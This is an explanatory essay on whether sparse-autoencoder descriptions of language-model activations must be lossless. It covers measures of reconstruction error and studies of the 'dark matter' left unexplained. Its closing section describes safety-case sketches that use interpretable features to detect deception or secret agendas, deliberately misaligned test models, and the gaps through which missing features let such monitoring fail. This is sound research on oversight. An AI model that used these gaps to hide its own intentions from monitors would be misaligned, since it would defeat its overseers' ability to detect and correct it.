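# Should explanations of neural network activations be lossless?

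## What does it mean to describe an activation without loss?

A large language model converts text into numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Anyone with a copy of the model can look at every number along the way, but hardly any of them will be meaningful to that person. Interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers into something people can read, such as a short list of concepts or an English sentence. Most of these translations lose part of the original. Some researchers think this loss makes them unsuitable for certain jobs in AI safety, such as showing that a model has no hidden behaviour of a given kind. Others think a partial translation will do if it is accurate enough. The question is difficult partly because "without loss" has at least three meanings.

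### Activations and the residual stream

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in its input. A 40-layer model processing a 500-token prompt produces 20,000 of these vectors.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and every layer of a transformer adds its result to a running sum, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this sum as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another only through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

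$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention module $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ brings in information from other positions in the text, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is a block of simple units, or neurons, that works on one position at a time. To "read" from the stream is to multiply it by a matrix, and to "write" to it is to add a vector. (The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each read.)

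A full account of the residual stream at one layer, across all positions, would cover everything the remaining layers receive as input. The stream is therefore an obvious thing to translate, but it is also hard to translate. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which is still few compared with the number of neurons writing to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results.

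Reading the residual stream one coordinate at a time doesn't help much. In theory, one could rotate the space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different coordinates. In practice, the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. The Anthropic paper *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension. But there is still no reason to expect any given coordinate to stand for something in particular.

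### Features and superposition

Researchers usually describe activations in terms of *features* instead of coordinates. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A classic example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

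This assumption has decent support and known exceptions. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and that adding a single direction to an activation can shift a model's behaviour in the intended way. They also list cases where a model spreads a concept over several interacting dimensions or computes it with nonlinear transformations. They conclude that linear features are a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

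A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are *nearly* at right angles. If features are directions, a model can therefore represent more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*, and it causes interference between features. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, a feature active at strength 5 along one makes the other look active at strength 0.5.

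In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between them, when the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. They trained a network to compress a vector $x$ of artificial features into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then to recover it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. Sparse features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere, and a negative bias $b$ followed by the ReLU removes small amounts of interference.

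Whether large language models also use superposition remains a hypothesis. The main observation behind it is that single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But such neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because the same paper gives a calculation in which mixing features in one neuron lowers the loss without any superposition. Take one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

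When a model uses superposition, representing more features than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many combinations of feature strengths add up to the same activation. The vector alone doesn't determine which combination is the right description, so choosing one requires a further assumption. Researchers usually assume sparsity, meaning they prefer a combination in which few features are active.

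### The sparse autoencoder

The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) turns that assumption into a training procedure. It is a small network, separate from the language model, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder computes a strength for every dictionary entry,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

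and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, $d_i$ the direction of entry $i$ (of length 1), and $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned parameters. The list of strengths $f(x)$ is the *code*, a word that can cover any re-description of an activation, including a text. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

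on average over a great many activations. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstructions and the right-hand term punishes codes with many or large entries. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. They worked on neurons inside an MLP, but the recipe carries over to the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains with the same two-part loss.

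The objective trades accuracy against brevity, so an SAE of this kind loses information by design. Suppose the activation is exactly $a$ times a dictionary direction, and the SAE has found that direction. The best strength $f$ minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. The reconstruction therefore falls short by $\lambda/2$ even though the dictionary is perfect. Researchers call this shrinkage, and newer variants avoid it. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry and leaves strengths above it unchanged.

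Removing shrinkage still doesn't make the code exact. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 active entries from a dictionary of 32,768 to describe activations of up to 2,048 dimensions. A sum of 128 directions can equal an arbitrary vector in that space only by chance, or because the activations have the sparse structure that the method assumes. The difference, $x - \hat{x}$, is called the *residual error* and is unrelated to the residual stream.

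### Three standards of exactness

The strictest standard is that every possible vector in the activation space can be recovered from its code, which means the map from vectors to codes must be invertible. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare ways of mapping a model's hidden vectors into a new space where single dimensions might correspond to concepts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) states that such a map should be invertible, and gives the example of multiplication by an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. An SAE alone does not meet this condition, but it does if the code also includes the residual error. Meeting the condition does not make a code readable, since any random rotation is lossless and the rotated coordinates are as unreadable as the original ones.

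A weaker standard asks for exact recovery of only the activations that occur on some dataset. A numbered table of a million activations can meet this standard if each activation's code is its number in the table, but it can't recover any other vector. How demanding the standard is therefore depends on how much the dataset covers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models map different prompts to different activations, both at initialisation and after training. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two prompts that produced the same activations, and their algorithm recovers the exact input text from the hidden activations. The prompt is therefore a lossless code for any activations the model can actually produce, since running the model on the recovered text reproduces them. This code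 is in plain English, but it doesn't explain how the model interpreted the text.

The difference between "every vector" and "every vector the model produces" matters because researchers edit activations. They add directions to steer a model, or replace part of an activation to see what changes, and the result may be a vector that no prompt would produce. A code that is exact on natural activations may fail on such vectors.

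The remaining standard concerns the model's outputs. A code is *functionally lossless* if replacing the original activation with its reconstruction leaves the outputs unchanged, even if the two vectors differ. Some researchers train for this directly. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes SAEs whose training objective compares the model's output distributions with and without the substitution, instead of measuring the error in the activation. Such a code can omit any information that no later layer uses, so it is better suited to studying what the model acts on than to finding everything the activation represents. Here too, the claim that the outputs stay the same applies only to some set of inputs.

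A code that recovers every vector also recovers those in any dataset, and replacing a model's activation with a perfect copy leaves its behavior unchanged. But a code can recover every vector in one dataset and fail on others, and a model can behave the same even when the copy is imperfect.

### Measuring what is lost

No SAE in use meets any of these standards, so researchers report how far a code falls short. The commonest number is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE). In the definition of Ognev and colleagues,

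$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where the sums run over the activations in a test set and $\bar{x}$ is their mean. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction on that set, and a code that returns the mean every time scores 0.

Two further measures test the effect on the model. Both require running it with the reconstruction substituted at one layer. One is the rise in *next-token loss*, also known as cross-entropy: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. Authors often convert the rise into a fraction recovered,

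$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{substituted}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}},$$

where "ablated" means that the mean activation, or in some papers a vector of zeros, has taken the place of the real one. The other measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original and the altered output distribution,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p_{\text{original}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{original}}(t)}{p_{\text{substituted}}(t)},$$

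summed over all tokens $t$ and averaged over positions. It is zero only if the two distributions agree everywhere.

These measures can give quite different impressions of the same code. Ognev and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of four language models with one to two billion parameters. On average, the SAEs explained 83.1% of the variance and recovered 96.3% of the loss, with a KL divergence of 0.274. The 96.3% somewhat overstates the code's quality, because the baseline is a model with one layer's activations wiped out, and almost any code would do better than that. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes a stricter measure, which is the compute needed to train a language model that performs as badly as the model running on reconstructed activations.

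Next-token loss can also stay nearly the same when KL divergence rises. It depends only on the probability of the token that actually followed, so a substitution can redistribute probability among the other tokens, or help at some positions and hurt at others, with little effect on the average. When Ognev and colleagues replaced the separate SAE for Google's Gemma 3 with one shared by all four models, the fraction of loss recovered fell only from 0.970 to 0.968, while the KL divergence rose by about a fifth, from 0.246 to 0.293.

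The widest gap is between error in the activation and error in the behaviour. Suppose a code reconstructs the activation $(3, 4, 0.1)$ as $(3, 4, 0)$. The squared error is 0.01 and the squared length of the activation is 25.01, so the code has lost 0.04% of the squared length. If a later layer multiplies the third coordinate by a weight of 100, it receives a signal of $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ from that coordinate in the original model and 0 after the substitution.

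Conversely, a reconstruction of $(3, 3, 0.1)$ has a hundred times the squared error but no effect if no later layer uses the second coordinate.

The size of a coordinate depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, so a weight of 100 is less contrived than it may seem. Elhage and colleagues point out in their toy-model paper that applying a linear transformation to a representation, and its inverse to the weights that act on it, leaves the model unchanged. Suppose we multiply the third coordinate by 100 and divide its weight by 100: the activation becomes $(3, 4, 10)$, the weight becomes 1, and the later layer still receives 10. Dropping the coordinate now removes 80% of the squared length. In a real transformer, the normalisation step limits how freely we can rescale, and only experiments can show how often trained networks keep something important in a small component. The example shows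 only that a low squared error doesn't guarantee that nothing important was lost. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* makes the same point about SAEs in general: one with any reconstruction error may miss the features most relevant to behaviour.

### From code to description

The loss discussed so far occurs in converting the activation to the code. But people can't read an SAE's code directly either, because it is a list such as "entry 3450 at strength 6.2, entry 1466 at strength 0.8". Someone has to describe what each entry stands for, and that description loses information too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly treats decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions as separate steps. The standard way to describe an entry is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and have a person or a language model state what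 they have in common.

Entry 3450 is one of the clearest in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, who describe it as a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active. That share rises to 98% when the entry's strength is above 5 and falls to 25% when the entry is barely active, so a reader who trusts the label at faint activations will be wrong about three times in four. The entry also misses some Arabic script, including examples of the prefix "al-", on which a different entry is active. These errors are separate from any error in the reconstruction. Even if every strength were exact, the label "Arabic script" would give less information than the number and would sometimes be false.

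Researchers therefore have to score descriptions separately. Ognev and colleagues use a test that checks, among other things, how clearly a description picks out the inputs that activate an entry, and they limit their main comparison to descriptions that pass a clarity threshold. An SAE's training objective doesn't reward directions that people can name, and some directions may not be nameable. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but that have no natural human description. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. This combines encoding and describing in one step, since the code is already prose.

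### The positions in the dispute

There are three arguments for exactness. First, if researchers could list every feature of a model and check each one, they could base a safety claim on the list (a proposal known as enumerative safety), but the list would omit any feature left in the residual error. Second, researchers can infer that a model is not planning something from the absence of such a plan in the code only if they know the code would have shown it. Third, an explanation that attributes a behaviour to certain features may be wrong if the part it left out caused the behaviour.

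The opposing view is that safety work seldom needs all of this. Bricken and colleagues asked only that their features explain "a significant portion" of what a layer does, and expected such features to help people monitor a network and change its behaviour predictably. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody knew to look for, and a discovery can be real even if the code that led to it left out a lot.

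## How much do current codes leave out, and is it only noise?

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a team at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's next-token loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By the more usual measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from replacing the activations with zeros, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

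The 98.2% figure overstates how well the SAE does because the baseline is so poor. The compute figure exaggerates the SAE's shortfall, since loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a modest rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute. The method could also produce a better SAE, because the team couldn't train this one to convergence.

### Newer measurements

Most of the later figures come from much smaller models with public weights. *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAEs, covers one SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's suite for its Gemma 2 models. This SAE has 16,384 entries and encodes activations from layer 12 of the two-billion-parameter model. Substituting its reconstructions raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05, compared with 12.44 under ablation, so it recovers about 98.8% of the loss. The rise of 0.11 means the model gives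 the correct next token about 10% less probability, on geometric average. The KL divergence is 0.10.

Some codes score higher but are no longer sparse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an SAE for the same model that recovers 99.7% of the loss with about 1,900 active entries per activation, though the activation itself has only 2,304 dimensions. As the OpenAI team notes, reconstruction becomes trivial when the number of active entries approaches the number of dimensions. The score also changes little with more training data. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.5%, compared with 99.7% for the one trained on 500 million.

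Google's newer suite uses sparser codes. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, with targets of 10 to 150 active entries and dictionaries of up to a million. They fine-tune a few of these SAEs on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence, which pushes the code towards being functionally lossless.

Variance explained can be even more misleading than loss recovered. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, gives an example from Pythia, a family of small open models. In the 410-million-parameter version, an SAE with eight active entries explained 96.1% of the variance in a middle layer, but substituting its reconstructions raised the loss by about 76%. In the 70-million-parameter version, an SAE of the same kind explained only 80.7% of the variance but raised the loss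 less, by 66%.

The larger model's activations vary more, with an average squared distance from the mean of 4,131, compared with 227 in the smaller model. Nearly all of the larger model's variation lay along one direction, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately will explain most of the variance even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. The larger model's SAE in fact had almost four times as much squared error per token as the smaller model's (161 against 44).

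Each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, though, which accounts for much of the rise in loss. With 32 active entries, ten times as much training cut the larger model's rise in loss from 29% to 8%. The sample was also small and the two models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the example is better evidence about the measure than about how SAEs scale.

These percentages are also hard to compare because researchers define the unexplained fraction in different ways, as StefanHex warned in *PSA*. Some add up the squared errors over all activations and divide by the total variance. Others divide each activation's squared error by its squared distance from the mean, then average the ratios. Suppose half the activations lie at a squared distance of 100 from the mean and half at a squared distance of 2, and the SAE makes a squared error of 1 on each. The first method gives 2/102, or about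 2%. The second gives (1% + 50%)/2, or 25.5%.

These figures all assume that the reader has the exact strength of every entry. The OpenAI team also tried replacing the strengths with predictions from simple descriptions, each a pattern of tokens that tends to activate the entry. In GPT-2 small, an early model whose activations have 768 dimensions, these predictions explained more of the model's behaviour than pairs of adjacent tokens did. That is a weak baseline, which suggests that replacing the strengths with descriptions loses far more than replacing the activation with the strengths, at least when the descriptions are this crude.

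### Would a larger dictionary remove the error?

If the residual error consisted only of features that the SAE had no room for, a large enough dictionary should eliminate it. The OpenAI team found that their results fitted better with a constant added to the usual power law. For GPT-4 they obtained

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained and $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE, as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. According to this curve, 9% of the variance would remain unexplained at any budget. An SAE that cost as much as GPT-4 itself ($C = 1$) would leave 14.6%, although this extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

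The height of this floor is uncertain. The team fitted another curve to SAEs trained to convergence with $k$ active entries, and its floor is $\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$. For $k = 60$ this is about 0.19, twice the 0.09 in the compute curve, and it stays above 0.09 for every $k$ small enough for the formula to apply.

The team hadn't expected a floor, because a big enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. If its entries filled the activation space so densely that every activation lay next to one of them, a single active entry would be enough. Such a dictionary would be about as informative as a numbered table of activations. The team tentatively suggested that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that some of the mixture might be plain Gaussian noise.

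To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors. The error scaled as dictionary size to the power of −0.04, compared with −0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes less than 3% of the error on noise but about 16% on activations. A mixture of the two would produce a curve that bends towards a floor, as the real curve does, but so would anything else that SAEs learn very slowly.

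### Three parts of the residual error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the residual error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and collected about 247,000 activations. They fitted simple linear predictors on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

They first looked for a vector $a$ such that $a \cdot x$ predicts $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared length of the error for activation $x$. Across SAEs and layers, the best predictor accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in squared length. Token identity, activation length and the model's own loss were much worse predictors, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

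Next they tried to predict the error vector itself, by fitting a matrix $B$ so that $Bx$ was as close as possible to $x - \hat{x}$. This accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance, and typically about half. The matrix did more than correct for shrinkage, though the reconstructions were about 10% too short. If it had only done that, $Bx$ would have pointed in nearly the same direction as $x$, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

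This splits the error into a *linear error*, $Bx$, and a *nonlinear error*, which is whatever remains after adding $Bx$ to the reconstruction. As the dictionary grew, with the number of active entries held at about 60, the linear error shrank and the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues therefore attributed the shrinking part to *absent features*, which a larger dictionary would learn.

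For layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained fraction as

$$\mathrm{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where $W$ is the number of dictionary entries. They put the nonlinear error at a constant 0.122. The linear error that would survive in an unlimited dictionary is therefore $0.186 - 0.122 = 0.064$, and the power-law term is the absent features. Evaluating the formula at different sizes gives the following split.

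| Dictionary entries | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.190 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

Growing the dictionary 64-fold, from 16,384 entries to a million, reduces the unexplained fraction by less than a third, and growing it another thousandfold would hardly reduce it further.

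The last two rows depend on several assumptions. The fit covers seven dictionary sizes, and over that range a curve that levels off at 0.186 is hard to distinguish from one that keeps falling very slowly. The nonlinear error was flat only at the middle layers and declined somewhat at the other layers Engels and colleagues checked. The extrapolation also fixes the number of active entries at about 60. If some activations contain a hundred features of similar strength, a code with 60 active entries will omit many of them even if the dictionary contains them all. The OpenAI formula gives nearly the same floor for 60 active entries, but it describes a different model, so I would give the match little weight.

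How much an SAE leaves out also depends on its training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope with SAEs trained on text from a single domain and finds that the specialised SAEs explain about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity tested. The same method can therefore capture some of what a general-purpose SAE leaves out, but the resulting code covers fewer kinds of text.

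### What the parts might be

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder. If the SAE has learned the $m$ most common features, its error is

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense remainder}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

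Here $w_i$ and $y_i$ are the true strength and direction of feature $i$, and $\hat{w}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the SAE's estimates. The dense remainder could be Gaussian noise or information that the model stores in some form other than single directions. The introduced error comes from the SAE's inaccurate estimates of features it has learned.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense remainder, while the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. They tested this on artificial activations made from an SAE's own output, so they knew the true features. They added Gaussian noise to the activation to imitate a dense remainder, or to the reconstruction to imitate introduced error. Each estimate correlated strongly with the kind of noise it was meant to measure (0.98 and 0.90) and only weakly with the other kind (0.14 and 0.10).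 But the method failed when the artificial activations were sums of random directions, so its success depends on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones.

If this interpretation is right, most of the error in a very large SAE comes from wrong estimates of known features rather than from missing ones, so a better encoder might reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of entries. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Either the dictionary directions are slightly wrong, or the nonlinear error contains something besides the SAE's mistakes.

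The linear error looks easier to deal with, and Engels and colleagues propose adding a dense channel to SAEs to carry it. McDougall and colleagues use a similar channel in their skip transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a sparse code plus an unrestricted linear map. Such a channel improves the reconstruction, but nobody can read a dense linear map as a short list of concepts, so it moves part of the error into the code without explaining it.

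### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In a 2024 test that Engels and colleagues discuss, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size, using SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance from the activation as the SAE's reconstruction. Gurnee then replaced the activation with either the reconstruction or the random point and recorded the KL divergence from the model's normal output.

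The SAE reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Errors accumulating across positions didn't explain it either, since the ratio stayed above two in almost every case when Gurnee altered a single token. The ratio was much lower, between 0.9 and 1.7, for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention modules. These ratios are averages, and many individual reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, while some were far worse.

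A reader tried to replicate the test on early attention and MLP outputs and got a different result for one of them, where random perturbations did a lot of damage. The reader suggested that the comparison might depend on the size of the error, with SAEs doing better than random points when reconstructions are poor and worse when they are good.

The more serious challenge concerns the baseline. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in two follow-ups, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, which replaced the random direction with the difference between two randomly chosen activations. The original baseline disturbed the model too little, likely because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a purely random direction points mostly where they vary little and where changes have little effect on later layers.

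The follow-ups weaken the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but they don't show that the errors are harmless. In the corrected comparison, an SAE error disturbs the model about as much as moving the activation the same distance towards a different one, roughly as one would expect if the error contained ordinary information.

### Could the leftover be noise?

Calling the residual error "noise" could mean that it is *unstructured*, with no pattern that a better code could exploit, or that it is *inert*, with no effect on what the model does. It can't mean that the error is random in the usual sense, because a language model computes the same activations whenever it reads the same text. Only an inert error would be safe to ignore, since an unstructured error could still influence the output.

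The evidence is fairly clear that the residual error as a whole affects the model's performance. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. If later layers did not use the nonlinear error, restoring it would have made no difference.

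Small errors can also do disproportionate harm. The OpenAI team found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as the others. SAEs reconstruct it with a low relative error, yet substituting the reconstruction damages predictions more than at other positions. The team attributes this to attention modules at later positions, which use this activation as a default target when there is nothing relevant to look up, so an error there can affect the whole text.

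It is harder to tell whether the error is unstructured. The finding that a linear map predicts half of the error is weaker evidence of structure than it may seem. The activation contains the error, since $x = \hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$, so a linear map could predict even pure noise from $x$ if the noise occupied its own set of dimensions.

The predictability of the error's *size* is more informative. If the error were symmetric noise, independent of everything else in the activation, a noise vector $n$ and its opposite $-n$ would be equally likely and have the same length, so no linear function of the activation could predict that length. Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in size with a linear function, so the error must depend on the content of the activation in some way. It could still be noise that is stronger in some contexts than in others.

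Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error. These explained about 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41% in the nonlinear error, and an automated test rated the entries from the linear error as about five percentage points more interpretable. The linear error therefore probably contains more unlearned features. The 41% would be easier to interpret if compared with the result for an SAE trained on random vectors with the same covariance, since a sparse code can capture some of the variance in almost any data. In another test, the SAE codes of earlier components predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so at least a little of it is related to features that SAEs find elsewhere in the network.

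The noise hypothesis rests mainly on the floor, the slow progress of SAEs on Gaussian data, and the persistence of the nonlinear error with larger dictionaries and better encoders. We would see the same results if the error contained information in a form that SAEs handle badly. Engels and colleagues cite circular representations in language models and "onion-like" ones in small recurrent networks, neither of which fits the assumption of one direction per feature.

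Swapping errors between prompts could help separate noise from computation that the code has missed. One could run the model on prompt A's reconstruction plus the residual error from prompt B, rescaled to the length of A's own error. If any vector of typical size and direction would do, B's error should repair much of the damage caused by the reconstruction. If A's error contains information about A, B's error should repair little or make things worse. Loss on the real next token is a better measure of the damage than KL divergence, because an arbitrary quirk of A's activation could affect the output distribution without helping the model predict the text.

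A more precise version would use prompts that differ in one known way, such as the result of an intermediate step in a sum. If changing only the residual error moves the model's answer towards B's, the error contains part of the calculation. Researchers would need to repeat this for many specific behaviours, because a component that matters on one prompt in ten thousand will barely change an average over all prompts.

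## Why would listing every feature help to show that a model is safe?

Rare components matter most to someone who wants to claim that a model will *never* do something. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because a model that answers a million test questions honestly may still deceive someone on the next question, especially if that question is unlike the others. Looking inside the model could in principle establish it, because the model uses the same weights on every input. If researchers had a complete inventory of the model's parts and understood how they work together, their conclusions could cover inputs that nobody had thought to test.

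In their 2022 toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues proposed listing every feature to help show that a model is safe. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but admitted that it was unclear how anyone could show this. They hoped for a *universal quantifier* over features, meaning the ability to make true statements that begin "for every feature of this model". Such statements require a complete list, because finding ten thousand features harmless doesn't show that the next one is harmless too.

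They also hoped that a list would reveal "unknown unknowns", the safety problems that nobody has thought of. A search for a known problem, such as deception, would miss these, but a researcher who reads the whole list doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

The obvious statement to aim for is "this model has no deception feature", but Elhage and colleagues explain that this is the wrong target. A model that can summarise a novel about a con man or warn a user about a phishing email has to represent deception somehow. They therefore suggest a claim about *circuits*, which are groups of features together with the weights that connect them. Their example is that no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. If $F$ is the set of all features, the claim is

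$$\text{for every } i \in F:\quad i \text{ represents deception} \;\Rightarrow\; i \text{ is not part of } X,\ Y \text{ or } Z.$$

X might be the circuit that determines what the model asserts in its own voice. The list must then include every deception feature, as well as every feature through which deception could influence X, since otherwise the influence could pass through an unlisted one.

### Who took up the idea

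*Toy Models of Superposition* called enumerating features a significant step towards such claims. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that brought SAEs to language models, credits Elhage and colleagues with the idea of "enumerative safety". It defines this as using a complete list of a model's features to explain its computations and thereby guarantee that it won't behave dangerously, and calls the idea an ambitious dream.

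*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, while safety depends on the worst case and on inputs outside that distribution. A complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over" and so a way to reason about everything the model does. Chris Olah of Anthropic described this idea as vague and highly speculative, and thought it would require solving both superposition and the problem of analysing very large networks.

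Some researchers have wanted more than a list of features. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the field's aim as completely specifying a network's computation, potentially in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

In 2024 Anthropic published a more practical version in a post that sketches three possible *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. The sketches are for hypothetical future models at "ASL-4", a planned level in Anthropic's safety policy. Developers could no longer argue that these models were incapable of causing a catastrophe or sabotaging safety tests.

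In the first sketch, the developer trains SAEs on every layer, has a weaker model label all the features, and picks out those related to worrying concepts such as secret agendas. Researchers then examine these by hand and sort them by how alarming they are. A feature for deception is of moderate concern because it will often be active for innocent reasons. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern, and the developer ends any session in which it activates.

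In this sketch, the developer tests whether SAE features are good enough detectors, without assuming that they are real components of the model's reasoning. Researchers deliberately train several misaligned models, then check that some features of concern activate every time these models misbehave and that switching those features off prevents the misbehaviour. In another test, one team builds a model with a hidden tendency to misbehave and a second team tries to catch it. These tests replace the claim about every feature with a claim about how reliably a set of detectors works on realistic examples. According to the post, none of the three sketches fully succeeds, and missing features are among the problems that seem hard to deal with.

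*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The 60-page report took six months and identifies nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. This is also an enumeration, but people can think of pathways to harm without decomposing the model, and a representative list doesn't have to be complete.

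### Listing features and unfolding activations

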